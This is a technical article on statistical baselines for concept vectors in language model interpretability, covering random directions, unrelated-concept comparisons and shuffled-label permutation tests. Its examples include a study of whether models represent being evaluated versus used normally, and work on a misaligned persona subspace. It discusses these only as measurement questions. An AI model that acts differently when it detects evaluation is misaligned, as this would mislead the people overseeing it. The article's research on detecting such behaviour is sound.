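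Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, plots a separation score against depth. The score is exactly ‖δ‖/√(tr Σ), where Σ is the average of the two groups' covariances. By the derivation above, it is also the standard deviation of d′ over random directions, so at a layer where the score peaks, random directions also separate the groups unusually well.

### Signs cancel in an average

A 2023 experiment on Llama-2-7b-chat matches the case with a ratio of 0.4. The experimenters used pairs of short scenarios, one more pleasant than the other. For each pair, they subtracted one scenario's activation from the other's, projected the difference onto a direction, and used the sign of the result to predict which scenario was more pleasant. In later layers, random directions averaged about 60% accuracy over ten draws. The direction from subtracting the activations for "Love" and "Hate" reached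 about 78%, and a trained linear classifier reached about 83%.

The experimenters had turned every direction, including the random ones, to point towards the more pleasant scenario, so the half that would have pointed the wrong way did not pull the average down to 50%. The formula predicts an average of 60% when ‖δ‖²/tr Σ is about 0.4. This does not require overfitting, since the groups differ a little along almost any direction. If the normal approximation holds, about one random direction in 70 would reach 78% and about one in 400 would reach 83%. Both results beat a typical random direction, but by less than a comparison with 50% suggests.

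A random-direction control gives an average AUROC of one half when the sign of each direction is not chosen. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, tested whether six open models represent the difference between an evaluation and ordinary use. They built a difference-of-means vector at each layer from 16 pairs of prompts, then used it to score 100 real user prompts and 100 prompts from an honesty benchmark. The AUROC at the best layer was above 0.7 in every model. As a control, they drew ten random directions at each layer, with a new sample of test prompts each time. The average AUROC was near 0.5 at every layer in all six models, and they concluded that the separation was specific to their vector.

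The average alone cannot support that conclusion. Reversing a random direction w turns an AUROC of 0.8 into 0.2, and both directions are equally likely, so the average tends to 0.5 even if most individual directions separate the groups well. This is why the table's second column is 0.50 in every row. The relevant null is the spread of AUROCs across random directions.

Heidari and colleagues plotted bands of one standard deviation and described them as tightly concentrated around 0.5. With 100 prompts in each group, sampling noise alone produces a standard deviation of about 0.04. If the bands are close to that width, an AUROC of 0.7 is almost five standard deviations from the mean and the conclusion holds. At a ratio of 0.4, the standard deviation would be about 0.16, and 0.7 would be unremarkable. The description suggests that the bands are narrow, but a standard deviation estimated from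 ten draws is accurate only to within about 25%. Using a few hundred draws to compute the 95th percentile of |AUROC − 0.5| at each layer would give a more reliable comparison.

The absolute value also counts reversed separation for both the concept vector and the random directions. For one model, Heidari and colleagues averaged the scores over all the tokens of each prompt and found an AUROC of about 0.3 in the middle layers, which they interpreted as real separation with the sign reversed. If an AUROC of 0.3 counts as separation for the concept vector, it must also count as separation for a random direction in the null distribution.

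In a second control, they used a statistic that does not cancel. They correlated each prompt's concept score with a rating of how openly the model's response mentioned being tested, and took the largest absolute correlation over all layers. The baseline was the highest value that random directions reached over several draws. In four of the six models, the concept vector's correlation was below this baseline. In the other two it was modestly higher, at 0.188 against 0.134 and 0.159 against 0.124. Without the baseline, a peak correlation of 0.15 might have looked like a weak link between what the model represents and what it writes.

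### Ratios that grow with the width of the model

Some researchers remove a direction from the activations instead of measuring projections onto it. Henry ablates a unit vector u by subtracting each activation's component along it, h′ = h − (h · u)u, and then measures how much of the separation between the two groups remains at the final layer. The experiment covered 17 concepts in 29 models, with ten random directions for each combination of concept and model.

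Ablating the concept direction reduced separation by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for random directions. The median ratio between the two was 2,552. In all 472 combinations that Henry analysed, ablating the concept direction reduced separation more than ablating any of the ten random ones, though with only ten random directions the p-value for a single combination cannot be below 1/11. The analysis excluded 21 combinations, mostly from the GPT-2 family, in which ablating the concept direction did not reduce separation at all, so the result covers only cases where it had some effect.

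The ratio of 2,552 depends on the width of the models as much as on their concepts. In a model of width d, removing a random direction w reduces the squared distance between the group averages by a fraction cos²(w, δ), which averages 1/d. Across the widths in Henry's sample, 1/d ranges from 0.020% to 0.195%, which includes the measured 0.07%. If ablating the concept direction removes 66.3% at every width, dividing by 1/d gives a ratio of about 2,700 for 4,096 coordinates and 5,400 for 8,192. In Henry's data, doubling the width did roughly double the ratio. Henry therefore treats the ratio as descriptive and bases the conclusion on the comparison with the ten draws.

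The same arithmetic applies to overlaps between subspaces spanned by several directions. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) extracted four directions for a reckless persona in each of four subject areas, and the resulting subspaces overlapped by 0.513 on average. Two random four-dimensional subspaces in 5,120 dimensions overlap by 4/5,120, or 0.00078, so the observed overlap is 657 times chance. In a model half as wide, the same overlap would be 328 times chance. Subspaces that Nadaf built the same way for writing style overlapped by 0.801, so an overlap hundreds of times chance was not specific to the persona.

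In another comparison, Nadaf replaced the theoretical null with a measured one. Fine-tuning three models on different kinds of bad advice shifted their activations in similar directions, with a sharing index of 0.90. The theoretical chance level was 0.014, but random modifications of matching form gave 0.11 after the same processing. The observed index is therefore about 64 times the theoretical baseline and about 8 times the measured one. The smaller ratio is more informative because its baseline includes similarity that the procedure itself creates.

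### Banks of random directions

A classifier that combines scores from many random directions can be much more accurate than one that uses a single random direction. This matters for concept bottleneck models, which score an input on a list of named concepts and then predict its class from those scores alone. A common version projects activations from a frozen image network onto a bank of concept vectors and trains a final classifier on the projections. High accuracy alone doesn't show that these projections measure the named concepts.

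In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the concept vectors with random ones. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, banks of random projections came close to the accuracy of same-sized banks of named concepts. Accuracy rose with the number of random vectors and approached that of the original network without a bottleneck.

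They explain the result with linear algebra. Each score is one linear equation in the unknown activation. If the activations lie in a subspace of 50 dimensions, 50 random scores almost always determine the activation. The final classifier can then undo the random projection and work from the original activation, regardless of which concepts the scores are named after. Real activations lie only approximately in such a subspace, but in the experiments accuracy rises as the reconstruction error falls.

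A classifier trained on concept scores can perform well even when the concept vectors are inaccurate, and a fixed final classifier can reveal the problem. Schmalwasser and colleagues used synthetic images of shapes with known colours and textures, and trained one set of concept vectors on visually different images. These vectors had an average cosine of only 0.47 with the correct directions. A classifier trained on their scores was still 100% accurate, but a fixed rule that mapped the correct concepts to classes was only 21% accurate.

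Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, reported a related effect with just two scores. They trained a network to output the probability that a handwritten digit was a four and the probability that it was a five, using data that contained neither digit. A second network used these two numbers to predict whether the digit was odd or even. It was 69% accurate, while true concept labels would have given 50%. They also found that concepts defined by random boundaries captured more of the data as more concepts were added. When a claim is based on the accuracy of K combined concept scores, the baseline must therefore combine K random scores and retrain the final classifier on them.

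### Whether random directions are too easy to beat

Critics of the isotropic baseline object that almost any vector built from activations will beat it. The geometry supports this objection, because a difference of means usually lies where activations vary a lot, while an isotropic draw spreads its length over thousands of coordinates that barely vary. A vector for text length or punctuation could therefore pass the test as easily as a vector for joy.

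Luo and colleagues measured how much passing this comparison rules out in an experiment on steering, which means adding a direction to the residual stream to change a model's behavior. At layer 28 of Qwen3-14B, they added a vector meant to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They scaled every direction to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount. The concept vector shifted the model's choice between two answers by 4.23 on their scale. Isotropic random directions shifted it by 1.12 on average, and 95% of them shifted it by less than 2.35.

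They then drew 320 directions from the eight-dimensional subspace where activations varied most. The cosines between these directions and the concept vector had a standard deviation of 0.338, close to the 0.354 (1/√8) expected if the concept vector lay entirely inside that subspace. The 95th percentile of the directions' effects rose to 3.84. The concept vector's effect of 4.23 was larger than those of all 320 draws in each family, so it passed both tests, but its margin over the 95th percentile fell from 1.88 to 0.39.

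Luo and colleagues also grouped all the directions they tested, including some built from the original examples, by their cosine with the concept vector. Directions with a cosine near 0.30 had an average effect of 3.07, which is 73% of the concept vector's effect and well above the isotropic 95th percentile. Outperforming isotropic directions therefore does not single out the concept vector, since many quite different directions also outperform them. These results come from steering one behavior at one layer of one model, so the percentages may not carry over to projection scores.

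The objection makes beating random directions weaker evidence for a concept vector, but failing to beat them is still informative. A concept vector that does no better than random directions, as in four of the six models in the correlation test by Heidari and colleagues, gives no reason to interpret its scores as a measure of the concept. Random directions can also be hard to beat. When ‖δ‖²/tr Σ is 4, one random direction in 20 classifies the texts with at least 97.5% accuracy, so a concept vector with 95% accuracy would not stand out among them.

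Covariance-matched directions are usually harder to beat than isotropic ones, but for d′ this depends on where the groups differ. In the example where 16 directions carry half the variance, suppose that δ lies entirely within those 16 and ‖δ‖²/tr Σ is 0.4. Matched directions then average about 63% accuracy with the sign chosen to fit, compared with 60% for isotropic ones. If δ lies entirely within the other 4,080 directions, matched directions capture almost none of it and average about 51%, which makes them the easier baseline. Running both baselines takes little compute, and the concept vector should beat the stronger one. Even then, the vector may represent some other difference between the two sets of texts. Comparing it with vectors built for other concepts can help detect this.

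## Comparing a concept vector with vectors for unrelated concepts

A text that scores 12 on a vector for joy may score between 9 and 14 on vectors for bridges, sugar and algorithms, even if it mentions none of them. The 12 is then not evidence of joy. Researchers check for this with an unrelated-concept baseline: they score the same text with vectors for concepts it lacks. They build these vectors in the same way as the joy vector, so they share much of its structure, which random directions lack.

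### Why unrelated concepts are a stricter comparison

Vectors built for other concepts by the same method as the concept vector reflect both the uneven spread of activations and the side effects of that method, such as the influence of prompt format or example-text style. Covariance-matched random directions reproduce only the spread.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) used vectors for 500 concepts in Gemma3-27B, an open model whose activations have 5,376 coordinates. The cosines between pairs of these vectors had a mean of 0.032 and a standard deviation of 0.281. The standard deviation for random directions would be 0.014, about a twentieth as large. The earlier formula gives an effective number of dimensions of about 13 for these vectors.

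A different method of building vectors gave almost the same figure. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) built 1,036 vectors, each from stories about a concept and stories about its opposite, such as warmth and coldness. In Qwen3-8B, which has 4,096 coordinates, the vectors had about 10.3 effective dimensions, which corresponds to a typical absolute cosine of about 0.31 between two vectors.

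The leading direction in this set is valence, the contrast between good and bad. It accounts for 23.8% of the vectors' squared length, so a typical concept vector has a cosine of about 0.49 with it, positive or negative. If a cheerful text moves an activation 10 units along the valence direction, the activation's score changes by about 4.9 on a typical concept vector but by about 0.16 on a random direction. A researcher who compared scores only with those on random directions would take the change of 4.9 as overwhelming evidence for the concept they were testing.

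### Scoring and ranking the vectors

The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose N comparison concepts that do not appear in the text, before looking at any scores.
2. Build a vector for each one with the recipe used for the concept of interest, including the same prompts, layer, token position, subtracted average and scaling to length 1.
3. Score the same activation with all N + 1 vectors.
4. Report where the concept of interest ranks among them.

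If b of the N comparison vectors score at least as high as the true concept, then

p = (b + 1) / (N + 1)

If three of 99 comparison vectors score higher than the true concept's vector, the true concept ranks fourth of 100 and p is 0.04. The smallest possible p-value with 99 comparison vectors is 0.01. The rank is the same for dot products and cosines, because every cosine divides by the same activation length. Centring can change the rank, because the shared mean overlaps more with some concept vectors than with others.

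Some vectors give nearly every input a high score, which biases a raw ranking. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote twelve short user messages, each meant to evoke one emotion without naming it, and scored them with twelve emotion vectors. The messages generally scored high on the intended emotion. But all twelve also activated the "loving" vector, including one about an eviction notice and one about a colleague who took credit for the user's work, so a high "loving" score is ordinary for this kind of message.

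To correct for this, a researcher can convert each vector's scores to z-scores using that vector's mean and standard deviation over a set of reference texts. Cosines for different concepts can have different centres and spreads, so Scherbakov and colleagues used z-scores when they tracked many concepts at once in coding agents and long chains of reasoning. The following table shows the effect on an example message.

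| Vector | Cosine with the message | Mean over reference texts | SD over reference texts | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loving | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Desperate | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 4.0 |
| Proud | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.02 | −0.5 |

"Loving" has the highest raw cosine, but "desperate" has the highest z-score and is the only one of the three whose score is unusual for this message.

The p-value is also valid only if the true concept is like a random draw from the comparison list. A list of abstract nouns is a poor match for "bread", because vectors for abstract and concrete words may differ in ways unrelated to the text. Comparison words should therefore resemble the true concept in word type and frequency.

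### Asking a model to think about a word

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) uses concept vectors to test whether a language model can change its own internal state on request. In one condition, Lindsey told Claude models to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In the other, the models were told not to think about the word. Both conditions used the same sentence, so the copied text could not explain a difference in the scores.

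Lindsey built vectors for 50 words by prompting the model with "Tell me about" followed by each word and recording the activation at the last token before the reply. Each vector was this activation minus the average activation for 100 other words. The score was the cosine between the vector and the activation at each token of the copied sentence. As a baseline, the token-by-token plots include a shaded band based on vectors for unrelated words.

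In Claude Opus 4.1, at a layer about two thirds of the way through the network, the "aquariums" score was high on some tokens under the "think" instruction and much lower, though still slightly above zero, under "don't think". In 16 randomly chosen combinations of word and sentence, the scores were on average higher under "think", with sharp peaks on particular tokens, but they were often above the baseline under "don't think" too.

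Lindsey then averaged over tokens, words and sentences to get a layer profile for each model. Every model scored above baseline under "think", and most did under "don't think". The gap between the two conditions usually appeared in the second half of the network and narrowed towards the end. It tended to be larger in earlier, less capable models.

The profiles also differed at the final layer, from which a model computes its next token. At that layer, the score for the word was still above baseline in the Claude 3 models but had decayed to baseline in Opus 4.1 and other recent models. Lindsey suggested that the older models had something like a "motor impulse" to say the word, while the newer ones had a "silent" representation with almost no effect on the output.

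This distinction depends on what "baseline" means in the layer profiles, which the paper does not make clear. According to a later replication, the profiles compare scores with zero, although the token-by-token plots use unrelated words as the baseline.

Zero is not an arbitrary choice. Suppose the comparison words are the same ones whose average the recipe subtracts. Each comparison vector is then a word's activation minus that average, so the vectors add up to zero:

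Σ (hᵢ − m) = Σ hᵢ − N × m = 0

Because the concept vectors average to zero, their dot products with any activation also average exactly zero, at every layer. Cosines average only approximately zero, because scaling the vectors to length 1 changes their relative weights in the average. Zero is still a reasonable estimate of the average score for unrelated concepts, but a researcher also needs the spread of those scores to know whether a positive score is higher than most of them.

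### A replication in 14 open-weight models

The replication, published in July 2026, covered 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, with 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters. It used Lindsey's words and sentences and nearly the same recipe. It inserted the correct sentence as the model's reply, so every model processed identical text. At each layer, it compared the average score with a 95% band based on vectors for unrelated concepts such as "umbrella".

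The main finding held under the stricter baseline. The scores of all 14 models rose above the band under "think", and the gap between the two conditions generally appeared in the second half of the network. Scores were close to the band under "don't think", though often slightly positive. Prompts that only mentioned the word produced a much smaller gap.

The replication found no consistent trend in the gap with model size in the Qwen or Gemma family, though a modest trend could be missed with only a few models per family. It divided each word's gap at its peak layer by the standard deviation across 50 sentences, because raw gaps are not on a common scale. Lindsey's larger gaps in less capable models came from unstandardised cosines, so differences in scale may explain part of that pattern.

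*Measuring Activation Control in LLMs* also found no clear relation to model size in 25 open models with 4 billion to 744 billion parameters. It measured raw projections and expressed the effect of an instruction as d′, relative to each model's variation when the prompt gave no such instruction. Nearly every model responded to "think", but most stayed close to the no-instruction level under "don't think". Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smaller models, had the highest overall score, which combined six measures of control.

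The Gemma 3 results in the replication required centring because a few massive activations dominated the raw cosines and made the profiles very noisy. The replication therefore subtracted the average activation over 50 prompts that asked for a sentence but did not name a word to think about. Because this average contained no information about the tested words, subtracting it could not remove the effect being tested. The other model families gave clean profiles without centring.

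### When the band hides a real change

A separate experiment shows that a real effect can be much smaller than the spread of scores on unrelated concepts. *Intentional Control of Internal States in Gemma 3 27B* repeated Lindsey's test and added a condition in which the prompt never mentioned the word. For the word "blood" and a sentence about a sunset, the author plotted a band for each condition, extending one standard deviation either side of the average score on 99 unrelated concepts. The three bands overlapped almost completely and were far wider than the gap between "think" and "don't think".

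The effect became clear when the author compared each word with itself, subtracting its score in the no-mention condition from its score under "think" for each sentence. The difference rose from about layer 30 of 62 and levelled off above layer 40. The corresponding difference for "don't think" was barely above zero.

A second method also showed that the activations carried the concept. The author used a natural language autoencoder, a model trained to describe an activation in words, and had another language model rate from 0 to 100 how clearly each description referred to the concept. The average rating was 54.4 under "think", 1.2 under "don't think" and 0.04 with no mention.

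These results are compatible because unrelated concept vectors overlap with a given sentence to different degrees. Suppose the vector for "blood" has a cosine of 0.03 with the sentence when the prompt does not mention blood, and 0.05 under the "think" prompt. Suppose also that scores on unrelated concepts have a standard deviation of 0.06, while changes in those scores between the two prompts have a standard deviation of 0.004. Neither "blood" score is unusual, but the rise of 0.02 is five standard deviations.

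Ranking the scores tests whether a researcher could identify the concept from one score without knowing the prompt, while comparing the changes in score tests whether the instruction moved the activation towards the concept. It is important to apply the same subtraction to unrelated concepts, because an instruction to think about anything might raise the scores on many vectors at once.

The author suspects that the effect was weaker in Gemma than in Claude Opus because Gemma's activations probably have fewer coordinates. Extra coordinates would narrow a band based on random directions, where the standard deviation is 1/√d, but not necessarily one based on concept vectors. The 500 vectors from the same Gemma model behaved as if they had about 13 dimensions, not 5,376.

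A weak result could also come from a poor recipe for building the concept vector. The author found that vectors from Lindsey's recipe were poor at distinguishing texts about a concept from unrelated texts in Gemma, and got better results by reading activations at the concept word. Before concluding from a low rank that a concept is absent, a researcher should check that the true concept ranks high on texts that clearly contain it.

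### Whether a representation is silent

Whether a final-layer score counts as silent can depend on the baseline. Suppose a word has a cosine of 0.12 two thirds of the way through the network and 0.03 at the final layer. At the final layer, 99 unrelated concepts have an average cosine of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.02.

| Baseline at the final layer | Upper limit | How a score of 0.03 looks |
|---|---|---|
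| Zero | 0 | Above baseline |
| 95% confidence interval for the average unrelated concept | 0.004 | Above baseline |
| One standard deviation across unrelated concepts | 0.02 | Above baseline |
| Range covering 95% of unrelated concepts | 0.039 | At baseline, so "silent" |

The confidence interval is narrow because it describes how precisely the researcher knows the average, and it shrinks as they add more concepts. The 95% range describes the spread of scores across individual concepts, so it does not shrink. Plots often show both as similar shaded bands, so the caption needs to specify which one is plotted.

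The 95% range applies to the score of a single word. A profile averaged over 50 words needs a narrower range, because averaging reduces chance variation. A researcher can construct this range by replacing each word's vector with that of a randomly chosen unrelated word, averaging the 50 scores, and repeating this many times. If the replacements are independent, the averages have a standard deviation of about 0.02/√50, or 0.003. An average score of 0.03 would then be far above baseline, although the same score for a single word would be within the 95% range.

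The band must also come from the same layer. Lindsey raised the possibility that in more capable models, a strong representation of the next token masks other content in the last layers. If that next-token content is perpendicular to all the concept vectors, it lengthens the activation and lowers the cosine for "aquariums". The cosines for unrelated concepts shrink by the same factor, so the word's rank among them stays the same, whereas comparing its cosine with zero would make the representation seem to decay.

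A representation can still be present when its score is well inside the right band, as the Gemma experiment showed when a real effect fell inside a wide band. To claim that a representation has disappeared, a researcher has to put an upper limit on what remains. For example, they could report that the final-layer score exceeds the no-mention score by at most 0.005, with 95% confidence, compared with a rise of 0.10 at the peak.

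Using the unrelated-concept band, the replication found silent profiles most clearly in the largest Qwen models it tested, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B. None of the Tulu models had them, and the smaller Qwen models and the Gemma models were hard to classify. The pattern also varied by word within Qwen3-14B, where the score for "mirrors" fell to baseline by the final layer while the score for "denim" stayed above it. An average over 50 words can therefore hide a mix of both patterns.

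The evidence is mixed on whether above-baseline scores amount to an impulse to say the word. In the replication, the Qwen and Gemma models assigned a high probability to copying the sentence correctly even when their final-layer scores remained raised. But when Gemma 3 27B wrote freely in the separate experiment, 712 of its 2,500 responses under "think" differed from the sentence, usually because it had added the concept, compared with 4 of 2,500 under "don't think". The author excluded these responses from the analysis, which may have removed the cases with the strongest effect.

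### Distant and close comparison concepts

Comparing a concept vector with vectors for distant concepts tests whether something related to the concept is present. Testing whether the score is specific to that concept requires vectors for similar concepts. For example, if a message scores higher on "afraid" than on "bread" and "algorithms", it probably has some emotional content. We can conclude that the emotion is fear only if the message also scores higher on "afraid" than on "angry" and "sad", after correcting for each vector's usual score.

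Vectors for similar concepts can be nearly parallel. In Scherbakov and colleagues' set, the warmth vector had a cosine of 0.943 with empathy and 0.850 with care, compared with a median of 0.163 across all the other concepts. An activation of length 10 that points along the warmth vector scores 10 on warmth, 9.4 on empathy, 8.5 on care and about 1.6 on the median concept. Ordinary variation between texts can easily reverse the 0.6 gap between warmth and empathy.

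Scherbakov and colleagues tested whether such close vectors are distinct. They split each concept's stories in half, built a vector from each half, and estimated the noise in the concept's vector from the difference between the two. In all three models, every concept was at least 2.4 times as far from its nearest neighbour as this noise would explain. Warmth and empathy are therefore different directions in these models, but the test does not show that their scores could be used to distinguish a text about warmth from one about empathy.

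Closely related concepts can also push a concept down the ranking. One group in the set, which Scherbakov and colleagues labelled "warmth & care", has 67 members. On a text about warmth, the warmth vector could rank 30th of 1,036 only because 29 other members of that group scored slightly higher. Researchers should leave such near-synonyms out of the list when testing whether a concept is present, and report the ranking within the group when testing whether the score is specific to that concept.

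Two similar concepts can serve as baselines for each other. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) built vectors for "apple" and "orange" from text and scored 100 images of each fruit at every layer of two models. Matching pairs of vector and image had higher cosines than mismatched pairs (p < 0.01). If one vector scores high on every image, or one set of images scores high on every vector, the matching and mismatched averages rise equally and the difference between them does not change. The comparison does not show which difference between the fruits produces the result. An "orange" vector that responded only to the colour could pass, so a stricter test would add images of carrots.

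Pain is a harder case because it often occurs with fear and other negative states. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) built a pain vector in each of 25 open models by subtracting the average activation for five kinds of control sentence, describing fear, anger or disgust, bad events, painless bodily sensations and neutral facts. In conversations, the pain vector responded to harm directed at the model but not to a user's suffering, while the vectors for fear and negative emotion did the reverse.

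This is evidence of specificity, but the vectors were not all built the same way. Tagliabue and colleagues built the fear and negative-emotion vectors by subtracting only neutral sentences. To see how much this matters, suppose pain, fear, anger and bad events share one negative component, and each of them, along with bodily sensation, also has a component of its own. All the components are perpendicular and equally long. If both vectors use neutral sentences as the baseline, the cosine between pain and fear is 0.50. If the pain vector uses all five controls instead, the cosine falls to 0.12, because the subtraction removes much of the shared component. The measured cosine between pain and fear also ranged from 0.12 to 0.58 when they changed the subtracted baseline.

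The same difference affects the conversation scores. In this calculation, a conversation that adds only the shared negative component raises the fear score about twice as much as the pain score. That could explain part of the weak pain response to users' suffering, though not the strong response to harm directed at the model. Building the fear vector against pain and the other controls would make the two scores comparable.

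## Rebuilding the concept vector from shuffled labels

Unlike baselines that use random directions or unrelated concepts, a shuffled-label baseline keeps the researcher's texts and method for building the concept vector. It only shuffles the labels that mark which texts contain the concept. If the resulting vector separates the groups as well as the original does, the original separation is weak evidence that the original vector represents the concept.

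### The procedure

1. Set aside some labelled texts as held-out data. Build the concept vector from the rest, then compute a statistic such as d′ or AUROC on the held-out texts.
2. Reassign the labels at random, keeping the same number of texts in each group.
3. Rebuild the vector from the shuffled labels and rescore the held-out texts. Repeat any other step that used the labels, such as choosing the vector's sign or the layer.
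4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times.
5. Compute the p-value with the same formula as for unrelated concepts:

p = (1 + number of null values at least as large as the observed one) / (1 + B)

The added ones count the true labelling. If the labels mean nothing, the true labelling is one more random labelling, so the observed value is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 values and comes first by chance with probability 1/(B + 1). Without the added ones, a researcher who ran 10 shuffles and saw none reach the observed value would report p = 0, although this happens by chance once in 11 times. The smallest p-value that 10 shuffles can give is therefore 1/11, or about 0.09, and reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 shuffles.

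Zhao (2025), in *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, used 636 short sentences, each with a score from −5 (collapse and despair) to 5 (compassion and peace) and one of seven ordered categories. Zhao trained simple linear models to predict the scores and categories from five kinds of text representation, then shuffled the labels 200 times and repeated the whole procedure each time, with the same 20 splits into training and test sentences. The true labels gave better results than every shuffle in all ten tests, so every p-value was 1/201, or 0.00498.

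Results with the same p-value can differ in strength. The predictions explained 79% of the variance in the scores for one representation and 63% for another. A p-value at its minimum shows only that no shuffle did as well, so the researcher should report the effect size alongside it. More shuffles make the estimated p-value more precise. When the true p-value is 0.05, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.015 with 200 shuffles and 0.0015 with 20,000.

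In step 2, a researcher can shuffle the labels of all the texts, as Zhao did, or only the labels of the texts used to build the vector. Shuffling all of them tests whether the labels have any relation to the activations. The null AUROCs then stay near 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.06 for 50 held-out texts per group.

Shuffling only the labels used to build the vector tests whether the true labels produce a better vector than an arbitrary split of the same texts. This test is usually harder to pass because the difference between two random halves behaves like a covariance-matched random direction. If the concept accounts for much of the variation in the activations, many shuffled vectors will separate the true held-out groups well, half of them with the sign reversed.

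### Why the examples that built the vector cannot test it

Held-out data matter because a difference of means always separates the examples that produced it. Suppose each group has n examples, the labels are meaningless, and the activations have covariance Σ. Each group's average has covariance Σ/n, so the difference d between the averages has mean zero and covariance 2Σ/n. The expected squared length of d is 2 tr(Σ)/n.

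The score uses the unit vector v = d/‖d‖. On the building examples, the gap between the groups' mean scores is d · v, which is simply the length of d:

gap ≈ √(2 tr Σ / n)

The variance of scores within a group is

vᵀΣv = dᵀΣd / ‖d‖² ≈ (2 tr Σ² / n) / (2 tr Σ / n) = tr Σ² / tr Σ

Dividing the gap by the square root of this variance gives

d′ ≈ √(2k/n), where k = (tr Σ)² / tr Σ²

This k is the effective number of dimensions from the section on random directions. With 50 examples per group and equal variance in all 4,096 directions, k is 4,096 and d′ is about 12.8, so the two groups separate perfectly even though the labels are meaningless. If the variance is concentrated in fewer directions, so that k is 50, d′ is about 1.4.

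| Examples per group | k = 10 | k = 50 | k = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | d′ 1.1, AUROC 0.79 | d′ 2.5, AUROC 0.96 | d′ 22.6, AUROC 1.00 |
| 50 | d′ 0.6, AUROC 0.67 | d′ 1.4, AUROC 0.84 | d′ 12.8, AUROC 1.00 |
| 500 | d′ 0.2, AUROC 0.56 | d′ 0.4, AUROC 0.62 | d′ 4.0, AUROC 1.00 |

The separation arises because each example is part of its own group's average. This pulls the vector v slightly towards the example, and in a space with many dimensions these small pulls add up to a large gap. Held-out examples have no influence on v, so their expected gap is zero. With 50 held-out texts per group, d′ varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.2.

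With only 16 pairs of prompts, as in the study by Heidari and colleagues, a concept vector built from shuffled labels could reach an AUROC of 0.96 on the prompts used to build it. They tested on separate prompts, so this inflation did not affect their results.

A permutation test on the examples used to build the concept vector is still valid, because the vectors built from shuffled labels are also scored on the examples they were built from. But the test may be unable to detect anything, because the true labels cannot do better if every shuffle gives an AUROC of 1.00.

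The same problem can arise when researchers compare two directions. In *I Predict Therefore I Am*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) studied 27 concepts using word pairs such as "accept" and "accepts". For each concept, they measured how well the average difference between the paired words aligned with the weights of a trained classifier. They used the same pairs for both directions and acknowledged that this could inflate the alignment, since both would fit the same chance differences.

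To check for this, they built the difference from half of each concept's pairs and the classifier from the other half. They also trained classifiers on shuffled labels. They report that the alignment held up. The split is the more informative check because, in the shuffled version, the concept direction still came from the true labels. The two directions therefore no longer fitted the same chance differences, and the baseline could not show how much alignment those differences create. A shuffled baseline for the original analysis would have to rebuild both directions from the same shuffled labels.

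### Shuffling with and without rebuilding

Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Axis*, ran four permutation tests on the same data and got very different p-values. They asked language models to answer questions in 75 social roles, 15 at each of five levels, from individuals such as a worried parent (level 1) to global actors such as the president of the World Bank (level 5). For each role, they averaged the activations over 1,200 responses. Their axis is the average for the 30 roles at levels 4 and 5 minus the average for the 30 roles at levels 1 and 2, so it doesn't use the level 3 roles.

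At layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, the average projection rose from 0.5 at level 1 to 11.1, 17.3, 22.6 and 23.3 at the higher levels. The rank correlation between the roles' projections and their levels was 0.947 in Qwen and 0.946 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The axis's cosine with the first principal component, the direction along which the 75 role vectors vary most, was 0.972 in Qwen and 0.960 in Llama.

The table gives the p-values from 20,000 shuffles per test.

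| Null | Rank correlation, Qwen | Rank correlation, Llama | Alignment with first component, Qwen | Alignment with first component, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the levels of all 75 roles and rebuild the axis | 0.1310 | 0.0710 | 0.0011 | 0.0007 |
| Shuffle which of the 60 roles go at each end and rebuild | 0.1541 | 0.0896 | 0.0026 | 0.0016 |
| Build the axis from 30 random roles minus another 30 | 0.1315 | 0.0722 | 0.0014 | 0.0011 |
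| Keep the original projections and shuffle the levels | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | – | – |

With fixed projections, the null correlations are close to zero. For 75 roles their standard deviation is about 0.12, so the observed correlation of 0.947 is about eight standard deviations above zero, and none of the 20,000 shuffles produced a correlation close to it. But this test keeps the axis fixed, and the true levels of 60 of the 75 roles determined that axis. Shuffling the labels afterwards does not remove their influence, so Qin and colleagues describe the result as conditional on the observed axis.

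The test for the rebuilt axes is different. It measures how often an arbitrary contrast between roles orders them by their true levels as well as the real axis does. Two of these nulls must use the true levels because they only assign roles to the ends of a contrast, without producing a new set of five levels. The full shuffle appears to use the true levels too, since its p-values almost match those of the random contrast.

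The formula for building examples supports this reading. The role vectors in Qwen have about 3.4 effective dimensions, so with 30 roles at each end, meaningless labels would typically give a d′ of about 0.5 on the roles used to build the axis. If the comparison used the shuffled levels, a gap that small could not produce a rank correlation of 0.947 in 13% of shuffles.

About one in eight arbitrary contrasts orders the roles at least as well as the real axis. This happens because the first principal component accounts for 52.6% of the variance among the role vectors in Qwen and closely follows the levels. A contrast between two random sets of roles often points largely along this component, in one direction or the other, and the test ignores the sign.

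The weaker p-values are therefore poor evidence against the ordering, but they do undermine the narrower claim that this particular axis orders the roles unusually well. The principal component is better evidence for the ordering, because its calculation uses no labels and few arbitrary contrasts align with it as closely as the real axis does.

Level 3 falls between the lower and higher levels, with p-values of about 0.02 in Qwen and 0.005 in Llama under the nulls that rebuild the axis. This position is a real prediction because level 3 was not used to build the axis. The gap between levels 4 and 5 has p-values between 0.31 and 0.42 in every test, so there is no good reason to treat those two levels as distinct.

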